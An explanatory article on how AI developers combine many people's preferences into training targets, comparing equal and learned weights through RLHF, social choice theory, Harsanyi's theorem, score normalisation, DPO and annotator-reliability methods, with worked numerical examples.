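# Equal or Learned Weights for Combining Many People's Preferences in AI Alignment

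## How people's preferences are combined to train an AI system

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in keeping with what people intend and value. In this field, preference aggregation means combining many people's judgements about how an AI system should behave into a single training target. People often disagree about this, so whoever trains a shared model must decide how much each person or group counts. Developers usually express that decision as a set of weights. They multiply each person's or group's score by its weight, then add up the results. They can set equal weights in advance or estimate the weights from data, and the choice can change what the model learns to do.

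### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train a model on human judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

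In the second step a person, usually called an annotator, reads a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward r. Most developers link rewards to choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

If two answers have the same reward, the formula predicts an even split. If the rewards differ by 1, it predicts that 73 percent of choices go to the answer with the higher reward, and if they differ by 2, 88 percent. Fitting means adjusting the rewards to maximize the probability the formula gives to the recorded choices.

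In the third step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when this penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward can greatly change how likely each answer is. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(β × gap), where β grows as the penalty weakens. With β at 10, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by more than seven. A slight mistake in combining people's views can therefore make a large difference in what users read.

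After a model's initial training, developers no longer rely on RLHF alone. They also train the model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Lambert describes RLHF as dealing mostly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify, where there are no agreed correct answers.

### Where disagreement enters

Developers normally pool the comparisons without recording who made them. If two annotators choose opposite answers, the standard fitting method treats their choices as two noisy measurements of one shared opinion. That is sometimes right, but *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes that annotators can also disagree because a question is ambiguous, they interpret it differently, or they hold different values.

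*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, using feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of the comparisons go against the answer that mentions the grant. The fitted reward for that answer is then about 1.4 below its rival's, and the chatbot mentions the grant less often to everyone. Richer students gain slightly, but poorer ones may lose their route to college. The comparisons record only which answer each person preferred, so the fitted reward can't account for the size of that loss.

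Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooled fitting of this kind ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward that can be set independently for each answer. Real reward models score all answers with one set of parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases where such a model ranks one answer above another that every annotator prefers.

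A developer who pools comparisons has chosen a way of combining people's preferences, even if nobody discussed it. Each comparison counts equally, so an annotator who supplies 500 has ten times the influence of one who supplies 50, and people whom nobody asked have none. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly concludes that training on labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit combining rule, and that the result does not represent society's preferences.

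Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should openly choose the rule for combining preferences, using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. They expect this to produce fairer systems and wider acceptance, as well as better answers to factual questions, since a varied group is less likely to miss something important. They suggest that a jury could rank the answers to each prompt, and a stated voting method could merge the rankings before developers train a reward model. Alternatively, developers could train a model to predict each individual's ratings, then combine the predicted ratings of a representative sample.

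Social choice theory does not provide a single correct rule, however. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions unless it lets one voter dictate the result. Developers therefore have to give up one of the conditions, and choosing which one is partly a value judgement.

### Pluralistic alignment and separate models

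Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI systems respect the differing values of many people instead of one assumed set of values. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three versions:

- An Overton-pluralistic model lays out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
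- A steerable model faithfully takes on a particular perspective on request.
- A distributional model gives each answer as often as some reference population would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) compares three kinds of model using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic model would describe the cases for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for no change. A steerable model could give an answer that prioritizes people with limited mobility. If 50, 30 and 20 percent of residents held the three positions, a distributional model would give each position in the same proportion.

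A model that lists every reasonable view does not have to choose among them, though somebody must still decide which views are reasonable. A distributional model, which aims to give each answer as often as the population does, needs weights. Wu and Bodhwani calculate the population's answer frequencies by multiplying each group's frequencies by its share of the population and adding the results.

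Another option is to train several models instead of one shared model. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners who cannot agree on a restaurant and split up. For instance, each country could train its own system on its citizens' feedback. Personal settings apply the same idea to individual users. That works well for tone or length, but Halpern and colleagues note that there is little data on any one person, and that a model fitted closely to each user may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

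Some decisions about an AI system affect all its users, even when each can adjust the settings. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a study in which about 1,000 people ranked model answers, the company accepts that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone and says it invests in personalisation for this reason. It still sought the public's views on the defaults and on how far personalisation should go. Public institutions have less room to personalise. The US federal government may want one system that affects all its citizens, and Conitzer and colleagues remark that adopting two would amount to splitting the country.

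### The weighted sum

Suppose a developer has a score u_i(y) showing how well answer y suits person or group i. The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum:

R(y) = Σ w_i u_i(y), with every w_i at least zero and Σ w_i = 1

Here w_i is the weight of person or group i, and R(y) is the reward that developers train the system to increase. Sorensen and colleagues warn that estimating each individual's scores may take a great deal of data, which developers can reduce by grouping people, for example by nationality. The scores also need a common scale. If one group's scores are twice as spread out as they should be, answers are ranked as if that group's weight had doubled relative to the others'.

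For example, an assistant that answers questions about public services might follow either policy X or policy Y for a contested kind of request. Three groups have scored both policies from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Group C | Sum, equal weights per group | Sum, weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Minimum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
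| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Y wins by 0.63 to 0.50 when the groups have equal weights, but X wins when groups A, B and C have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Group B likes both policies equally, so the result depends on the other two. Group A scores X 0.2 higher than Y and group C scores it 0.6 lower, so X wins exactly when A's weight is more than three times C's.

The rules in the last two columns take a different form and use no weights. A developer who judges each policy by its worst-off group prefers Y by a wide margin, and one who takes the median score finds a tie. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules, set by one parameter, that ranges from the plain average to the minimum. The closer a rule is to the minimum, the more the scores of badly served people affect the result. Halpern and colleagues give an example of how the form can matter. One answer gives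 everybody a score of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are the same, but multiplying the scores favours the first answer.

Equal weights alone therefore do not determine the outcome. Conitzer and colleagues work through an election with 23 voters and three options in which every ballot counts the same. C comes first under the Borda count, A under instant-runoff voting, and B under the ranked pairs method.

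### Equal is not the same as fixed

People often confuse whether weights are equal with whether they are fixed or learned. Fixed weights are set before any candidate answer has a score, while learned weights are estimated from data. Equal and unequal weights both exist in fixed and learned forms.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) combines people's priorities for heart transplants using equal, fixed weights. It puts everyone's preferences on the same scale, then takes a plain mean, which gives each of the m stakeholders a weight of 1/m.

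Weights can be unequal and fixed. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) lets an organiser weight groups by population size or by institutional priority. Weighting by population gives larger groups more weight but gives each person the same weight, so the term "equal weights" is ambiguous unless the unit (groups or people) is specified.

*Unequal, learned weights.* Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, track how well the model serves each group during training and raise the weights of groups it has served badly. Other researchers estimate weights from past decisions, as Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*.

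Weights can be both equal and learned. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) tests an earlier version of the APPA rule that returns to a plain average whenever the groups' scores are nearly alike. The weights are then equal because of the current data, and they become unequal again if the scores diverge.

An argument against one of these choices may not apply to the other. Someone who distrusts estimated weights has a reason to fix them, but not necessarily to make them equal, because whoever sets fixed weights can make them as unequal as they like.

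### What bears on the choice

Whether developers should set equal weights in advance or learn them from data depends on estimation error, manipulation and legitimacy.

Estimation error is the gap between weights estimated from a finite sample and the best possible weights. If the best weights for A, B and C were 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, policy Y would win narrowly. With estimated weights of 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14, policy X would win instead, even though no weight is off by more than 0.04. Small groups make this error worse because, as Wu and Bodhwani note, dividing a population more finely can leave far fewer respondents for each estimate. In forecasting, researchers have repeatedly found that a plain average performs at least as well as estimated weights. However, forecasters can check their weights against actual outcomes, and it is unclear what preference weights could be checked against.

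People can manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences even when all weights are equal. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three evaluators who would honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to their honest rating of 3, while the median stays at 6. Learned weights add another way to manipulate the result, because people can also try to influence the data used to learn the weights. Under a rule that favours badly served groups, for example, a group may gain by appearing worse served than it is.

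A rule's legitimacy depends on whether the people it affects, including those who lose by it, have good reason to accept it. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that a model "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice follows whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget. OpenAI lists a related limitation of its own study, which is that people may find a process with many automated parts hard to interpret and so may not regard it as legitimate enough. In the public-service example, policy Y leaves group A 0.2 worse off, and its members may ask why. They can check and dispute "every group counts the same" for themselves, but to accept a learned weight they would also have to trust a dataset and an estimation method. They might still reject equal weights, because if A has a million members and C has ten thousand, weighting the groups equally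 gives each person in C a hundred times the influence of each person in A.

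## What counts as equal weight

In the public-service example, groups A, B and C each had a weight of one third, and policy Y beat policy X by 0.63 to 0.50. Suppose A makes up 60 percent of the population, B 30 percent and C 10 percent. If every person has the same weight, the groups' weights become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and X wins by 0.67 to 0.61. The scores are the same in both calculations, but the second gives equal weight to people instead of groups. Developers can also give equal weight to each comparison.

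### Groups, people and comparisons

Pooling comparisons without adjustment gives more influence to people who label more, which can change the result again. Suppose a sample has 60 people from A, 30 from B and 10 from C. Members of A and B supply 20 comparisons each, while members of C, who care more about the question, supply 100 each. C then supplies 1,000 of the 2,800 comparisons. If developers weight each group's score by its number of comparisons, Y wins by 0.64 to 0.51.

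Real datasets can be more lopsided than this. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected feedback for an early chatbot. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80 percent of the data, or 4 percent each on average. The researchers dropped comparisons in which the worker reported only the weakest available preference, and weighted the rest equally regardless of how strong the preferences were.

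The people who supply the most data may also differ from everyone else. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives the example of an AI assistant trained on past reviews for a large conference. Senior researchers, people at top institutions and native English speakers tend to write more reviews, so the assistant learns mostly from them. Developers could instead fit a model to each reviewer and average the models with equal weights. The course describes this as fairer but higher in variance. Someone who wrote three reviews would count as much as someone who wrote sixty, so the noise in those three reviews would have more effect.

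Equal weights per group remove the effect of volume, but the result then depends on how the developer draws the groups, even when nobody's preferences change. If the developer divides A into four regional groups with identical views, A holds four of the six shares and X wins. With three regional groups, X and Y tie. Merging B and C also makes X win, if the merged group's score is the average over its members.

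| Unit that counts equally | Weights of A, B, C | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Person | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Comparison, when C's members each supply five times as many | 0.43, 0.21, 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Group, after A splits into four | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Group, after B and C merge | 0.50, 0.375, 0.125 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

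Equal weights per person don't change when somebody redraws the groups. They still depend on who belongs to the population, which might be the assistant's users, a country's citizens or everyone the assistant's answers affect.

### Scores without a common scale

Naming the unit is not enough, because a weight means nothing until someone has fixed the scale of the scores it multiplies.

Statisticians routinely standardise predictors such as exam marks and years of experience by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. The psychologist Robyn Dawes's results on the success of unit weights concern predictors on this kind of common scale. Standardising is a convenience for forecasters, who can check afterwards whether the combined score predicts anything. But standardising people's preferences amounts to declaring that one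 person's typical gain or loss matters as much as another's, and nobody can check by later measurement whether that was right.

Giving people equal weight is difficult because their separate preferences don't provide a common unit for comparing them. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. If each has consistent preferences, including preferences about gambles, an economist can represent them with utilities, numbers that are higher for the options a person prefers. But the unit of those numbers is arbitrary for each person, so nothing in Alice's and Bob's separate choices makes it true that the difference in utility between her two options is twice as large as the difference between his.

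### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up people's utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns an observer who ranks lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities, on behalf of society. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, state it with three premises:

1. *Expected utility.* Each person's preferences, and the observer's, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. They rank every pair of lotteries consistently and without sudden jumps, and the ranking of two lotteries stays the same when both are mixed in equal proportion with a third. It is then possible to give each outcome a utility and rank lotteries by their average utility.
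2. *Strong Pareto.* If everyone finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q, so does the observer. If at least one person also strictly prefers p, the observer strictly prefers it too.
3. *Independent Prospects.* For each person there is some pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference.

It follows that the observer's utility v₀ is a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

v₀(p) = Σ w_i v_i(p) + c, with every w_i greater than zero

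Under the second premise, the observer is indifferent whenever everyone else is, so the observer's utility can depend only on theirs. Under the first premise, all these utilities are averages over outcomes, so the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. Strong Pareto makes the weights positive, and Independent Prospects makes them unique once someone has chosen a utility function for each person and for the observer.

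But the premises do not fix the weights. An observer who gives three people weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 satisfies all three premises, as does one who gives each person a third. The weights also depend on the scale chosen for each person's utilities. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* shows that the weights and scales can often be identified separately, but only by giving up the expected utility framework.

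Karni and Weymark obtain equal weights by adding a premise about impartiality. If one person prefers p to q as strongly as another prefers q to p, and everyone else is indifferent, the observer must be indifferent too. If the strength is d, the weighted sum gives w₁d − w₂d = 0, so the two weights are equal, and the same argument works for every pair of people. To measure strength, Karni and Weymark use a scale on which each person's worst outcome is 0 and best outcome is 1. They call this a normative judgment, and accept that it treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being even if they don't. They also discuss an older objection by the economist Amartya Sen, which Weymark later formalised. Expected utility theory only restricts how people rank lotteries, and an increasing, nonlinear transformation of someone's utilities represents the same ranking. If the transformed numbers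 were the true measure of well-being, the observer would no longer be adding up well-being.

The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want after more thought and learning. The post argues that an AI must maximise some weighted sum of people's utilities or risk choosing an option that everyone thinks is worse than another. That follows if the theorem's premises hold, but commenters gave reasons to doubt them. One noted an unstated assumption that the population and its preferences are fixed. If they aren't, people could gain by creating or changing other people.

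Another commenter described one agent who wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another who wants to turn it into staples. It might be fairer to toss a coin than to give either agent everything for certain. But an observer who satisfies the first premise can't prefer the coin toss to both certain outcomes, because a lottery's average utility is never higher than the utility of its best outcome. A "utility monster" has utilities so large that they would swamp everyone else's. When asked about this case, the post's author suggested multiplying the monster's utilities by a small coefficient. That would work, but the coefficient would have to come from a moral judgment outside the theorem.

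### Normalising by range or by variance

Normalising means putting people's scores on a common scale. Range normalisation stretches or shrinks each person's scores until the gap between best and worst is the same for everyone. Variance normalisation rescales them until the standard deviation is the same for everyone. The two methods can give different results even for two people with equal weights.

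Suppose Mina and Omar score six proposals from 0 to 10. Mina finds three acceptable and three unacceptable. Omar loves one, dislikes another and has mild views about the rest. Both use the full range, so range normalisation changes nothing. Variance normalisation divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, which is 5.0 for Mina and 3.1 for Omar.

| Proposal | Mina | Omar | Sum, equal ranges | Sum, equal variances |
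|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 2.97 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3.23 |

Proposal 1 wins when scores are scaled to equal ranges, and proposal 6 wins when they are scaled to equal variances. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a point from Omar worth about 1.6 points from Mina, so his 7-point preference for proposal 6 outweighs her 10-point preference for proposal 1.

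Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour variance normalisation. They mainly discuss how a person should weigh moral theories they are unsure about, but apply the same reasoning to people. Their standard is that each person or theory should have "equal say", and they argue that range normalisation fails it by favouring anyone who sorts options into two levels, as Mina does. Sen had objected that the 0-to-1 scale was no fairer than other symmetrical scales, such as setting the worst option to 0 and the sum of all the scores to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that some scales do better than others, and give two sets of axioms that lead to variance normalisation. They also show that slightly different axioms lead to other methods, including range normalisation.

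Variance normalisation has its own weakness, because its result depends on the list of options. Adding a copy of proposal 6 raises Omar's standard deviation to 3.7 and lowers Mina's slightly. Proposal 1 then wins by 2.84 to 2.73, although nobody's opinion of any proposal has changed.

Normalising separately for each decision also removes information about how much is at stake. If there are only two options, everyone's two scores end up the same distance apart, whichever method the developer uses, so adding them up with equal weights is the same as a majority vote. In the college-admissions example, the 80 percent who would rather not read about the Pell Grant would win again, however badly that affected the other 20 percent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend normalising across all the decisions someone might face, which lets one decision matter more to them than another. They admit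 this is much harder, since it requires knowing roughly where each option falls among everything the person might have to choose between.

### When nobody chooses the weights

Most developers who pool comparisons never choose a scale explicitly, but the standard method contains one. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that pooled fitting ranks answers by Borda count, show that this is equivalent to a kind of normalisation. If each person always picks the answer they score higher, then

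Borda count of answer a = average over people of F_i(u_i(a))

where F_i(u_i(a)) is the percentile of answer a among all the answers in person i's own scores. Standard training replaces everyone's scores with percentiles and then takes a plain average over whoever supplied the comparisons. In Mina and Omar's case, counting ties as half a win, proposal 1 has a Borda count of 0.70 and proposal 6 has 0.60.

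Percentiles compress extreme scores, so an answer lands at the bottom of someone's list whether they find it disastrous or only slightly worse than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this ignores the urgent need of the low-income student but also limits the influence of people with extreme views. They prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's disagreement follows the same pattern for every answer. The choice of weights matters most when some answers divide people more than others, because the two rankings can then differ.

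Their experiments show a similar effect with two objectives instead of two groups of people. They trained reward models on the Anthropic data, in which workers judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons preferred the harmful answer for 52.4 percent of these prompts, and one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did so for 3.7 percent. A model trained on both sets did so for 25.1 percent, a compromise that nobody set directly.

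*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the Borda result to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used method that trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The paper takes the average reward across users as its target and proves that DPO does not always maximise it. In one example, three equally common types of user judge summaries of different lengths.

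| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, yet DPO ranks it first. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, types 1 and 3 each prefer medium to short 73 percent of the time, because their gap is 1. Type 2 has a gap of 3 in the other direction and prefers medium only 5 percent of the time. These percentages average 50.3, so medium narrowly beats short, and by symmetry it also beats long. Type 2's gap is three times as large as the others, but a probability can't fall below zero, so most of the extra strength isn't reflected in the average percentage.

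DPO's ranking also depends on which answers developers compare. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one answer's share of the alternatives from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two. They tested this on 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating each option as a possible answer and estimating each political group's rewards from how often its members chose each one. Changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. The exact counts depend on the choice model used to estimate the rewards, but a developer who gives every person the same weight can still change the outcome by choosing which answers to compare.

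Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them. Developers therefore need to know something about who made each choice. They could train a separate reward model for each type of user and average the results. In a test with three simulated user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, a method that used labels from all three raised agreement with the true average ranking from DPO's 67.4 percent to 71.7 percent.

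Averaging fitted rewards does not avoid the problem of scale either. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' rewards reflects how consistently someone chooses between them. Someone who picks the same answer 98 percent of the time has a gap about four times as large as someone who picks it 73 percent of the time. A careful annotator with mild views may therefore outweigh a careless one with strong views, even at equal weight. Shirali and colleagues call the average the natural choice, but they also describe which rule to use as a social and policy question and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

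### Averaging people's ranking rules

Developers can also combine people's ranking rules instead of their scores for particular answers. A linear ranking rule gives each item a score by multiplying its features by a set of coefficients and adding the results. One person's rule for ranking kidney transplant patients might put a large coefficient on age and a small one on waiting time. The usual way to combine such rules is to average the coefficients, with each person or group weighted by its share of the population.

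*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging people's coefficients with equal weight can produce rankings that entirely ignore a minority's preferences. Suppose 60 percent of people rank by coefficients θ and the other 40 percent by the opposite, −θ. The average is 0.6θ − 0.4θ = 0.2θ. Rankings depend only on the relative sizes of the coefficients, so 0.2θ ranks everything as θ does. The rule never ranks any pair of items the way the minority wants.

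Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean instead. It treats each rule as an arrow and finds the arrow with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to those arrows. If items' features are spread evenly in all directions, two rules disagree on a share of pairs equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. In the example, the angular mean lies 72 degrees from the majority's rule and 108 from the minority's, so it agrees with them on 60 and 40 percent of pairs. Under the same assumption about features, Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean's long-run rate of agreement with each group is at least that group's share of the population.

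Proportional agreement is not always a sensible compromise, though. If the 60 and 40 percent in this example disagree about one feature and ignore a second, the angular mean puts a coefficient of 0.31 on the disputed feature and 0.95 on the ignored one, so each side gets its share of agreement largely by chance.

Baharav and colleagues also compared five ways of combining people's rules, using three real datasets on self-driving car dilemmas, kidney allocation and food donations. The methods gave almost identical results because people's rules were already similar. The ordinary average and the angular mean were never more than 1.2 degrees apart. To create more disagreement, they kept only the two features on which people differed most. They then scored each method by how the worst-served person fared relative to a proportional share, where 1 means exactly that share. On the kidney data, the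 ordinary average scored 0.3 and the angular mean 3.3.

In the kidney data, the angular mean raised the worst-served person's agreement from less than 0.1 percent of pairs to about 0.8 percent. That is more than a proportional share, but with 404 people in the data, a proportional share was only about 0.25 percent. A method called Proportional Sequential Borda reached about 19 percent on the same data. It starts with equal weights, but each time it places an item in the ranking, it lowers the weights of the people whose preferences helped put it there.

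## What learned weights are learned from

Proportional Sequential Borda adjusts people's weights according to how well each person has fared so far. Developers could instead adjust weights according to how often people are right, or how often they agree with others. Each of these learned weights estimates a different quantity, its target, which determines what evidence could show the weight to be wrong.

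| Target | Question behind the weight | Evidence that would show the weight to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is this rater right? | The rater's record on new questions with verified answers |
| Agreement | How well do this rater's answers fit everyone else's? | Verified answers, or dissenting choices that stay the same when someone repeats the question |
| Service | How badly does the model serve this group? | Members' own reports of how well it serves them |
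| Population share | How many people hold this view? | A count of people's first choices |
| An AI judge's opinion | Who matters most in this case? | Weights that change when someone rewords the question, or objections from the people affected |
| Past decisions | How did earlier decision-makers trade people off? | Their choices in cases left out of the fitting |

### Accuracy against a verified answer

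Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely beforehand. Rater i is right with probability p_i, and the raters make their mistakes independently. Each vote for A then multiplies the odds that A is correct by p_i / (1 − p_i), and each vote for B divides the odds by the same kind of factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule adds up the votes for each answer with these weights:

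w_i = log(p_i / (1 − p_i))

*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) gives a short proof that no other rule makes fewer errors, and traces the result to papers from 1982 and 1984. Raters who are 90, 60 and 60 percent accurate get weights of about 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first outvotes the other two. If the first votes for A and the others for B, the odds in favour of A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so A is correct 80 percent of the time. The weighted vote is right on 90 percent of questions, compared with 79 percent for a simple majority vote.

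*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weights to combine the answers of several language models. It derives how accurate one rater must be to outweigh all the others together. Against two raters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the threshold is about 69 percent. If everyone is equally accurate, the weights are equal and majority voting is the best rule. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is right 30 percent of the time gets −0.85, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

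These weights are sensitive to errors in the estimated accuracies, especially near 100 percent. A rater who is 90 percent accurate has a 35 percent chance of answering ten test questions correctly, which would give them an estimated accuracy of 100 percent and an infinite weight. The assumption that raters make errors independently can also fail. Three raters who are 70 percent accurate have a total weight of 2.54 and outvote one who is 80 percent accurate, with a weight of 1.39. But if all three copied their answer from the same website, their combined weight should be only 0.85, and the more accurate rater should win. A developer can discover either mistake by testing the weighted vote on new questions with verified answers.

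### Agreement with other raters

Verified answers are often expensive or unavailable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied this problem in medical records, where observers make errors and the patient's true condition may be unknown. Their method uses expectation–maximisation (EM) to estimate the true answers and each observer's error rates together. It alternates between estimating each observer's accuracy from the current guesses about the true answers and revising those guesses by giving more weight to accurate observers.

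In the full model, each rater has a separate set of error rates for each possible true answer (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*). The example below gives each rater a single accuracy and treats A and B as equally likely.

Five annotators compare six pairs of chatbot answers. In pairs 1 to 3, one answer contains an obvious mistake and everyone picks the other. In pairs 4 to 6, one answer is blunt and the other tactful. Ana, Ben and Cleo always prefer the blunt one, and Dan and Eve always prefer the tactful one.

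| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | B | B |
| 3 | B | B | B | B | B |
| 4 | A | A | A | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | A | A |
| 6 | A | A | A | B | B |

The procedure can start by using each answer's vote share as its probability of being correct, which is 1 for the unanimous answers and 0.6 for the blunt ones. Ana's estimated accuracy is then (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.6) / 6 = 0.8, and Dan's is (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.4) / 6 = 0.7. With these accuracies, the odds that the blunt answer is correct are (0.8/0.2)³ / (0.7/0.3)² = 11.8, which is a probability of 92 percent. This raises Ana's estimated accuracy and lowers Dan's, and the next round widens the gap further.

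| Round | Accuracy of Ana, Ben and Cleo | Accuracy of Dan and Eve | Probability that the blunt answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.9999 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Dan and Eve have an accuracy of 50 percent and a log-odds weight of zero, even though they agreed with each other on every pair. If the group had agreed on only two pairs and split on four, their accuracy would have fallen to 33 percent and their weight to −0.69, so each of their votes would have counted against the answer they chose.

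The ratings don't show that the blunt answers are better. If the procedure started from Dan and Eve's choices, it would estimate their accuracy at 100 percent and the other three people's at 50 percent. The method selects the majority's version because it makes the recorded ratings 64 times more probable, a factor of two for each pair. That advantage comes entirely from fitting three people's choices perfectly instead of two people's.

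Bonald and Combes describe a related ambiguity. Reversing every true answer and replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the probability of the ratings unchanged, so the method requires assuming that raters are better than chance on average. Pullin and colleagues make a similar assumption in their software, using a weak prior that raters are right about 60 percent of the time. They include a prior partly because EM often produces estimates of exactly 0 or 1, which they consider implausible.

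These assumptions are useful when a true answer exists. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, and collects three labels for each item. Majority voting recovered 81.2 percent of the true labels, and Dawid–Skene recovered 88.2 percent. Without the adversarial annotators, Dawid–Skene's advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points, and a simpler reliability-weighted vote gave almost exactly the same results as majority voting.

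On questions of opinion, the same kind of method can score dissenters as if they were careless. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of scoring annotators' reliability on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers, people who answer without doing the task. One dataset contains 123 people's judgements of harmful language, and the other 207 crowdworkers' opinions about their work. The methods often removed honest annotators who disagreed with others. On the crowdworker survey, removing low-scoring people never identified spammers more accurately than removing nobody. Every method moved the average answers further from those of the honest group once it had removed more than about 5 percent of annotators.

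The methods assume that spammers answer at random, but most of the spammers looked like everyone else. The recognisable ones tended to repeat the same answer, and someone who always gives the most popular answer can often agree with others. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) criticises standard measures of agreement for a similar reason, arguing that high scores require removing divergent annotators or labels.

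A developer could repeat Dan and Eve's comparisons later with the two answers in the opposite order. If they chose the tactful answers again, it would be wrong to treat their low accuracy scores as a sign of carelessness. Someone who always clicked on the first answer would fail this test because their choices would change.

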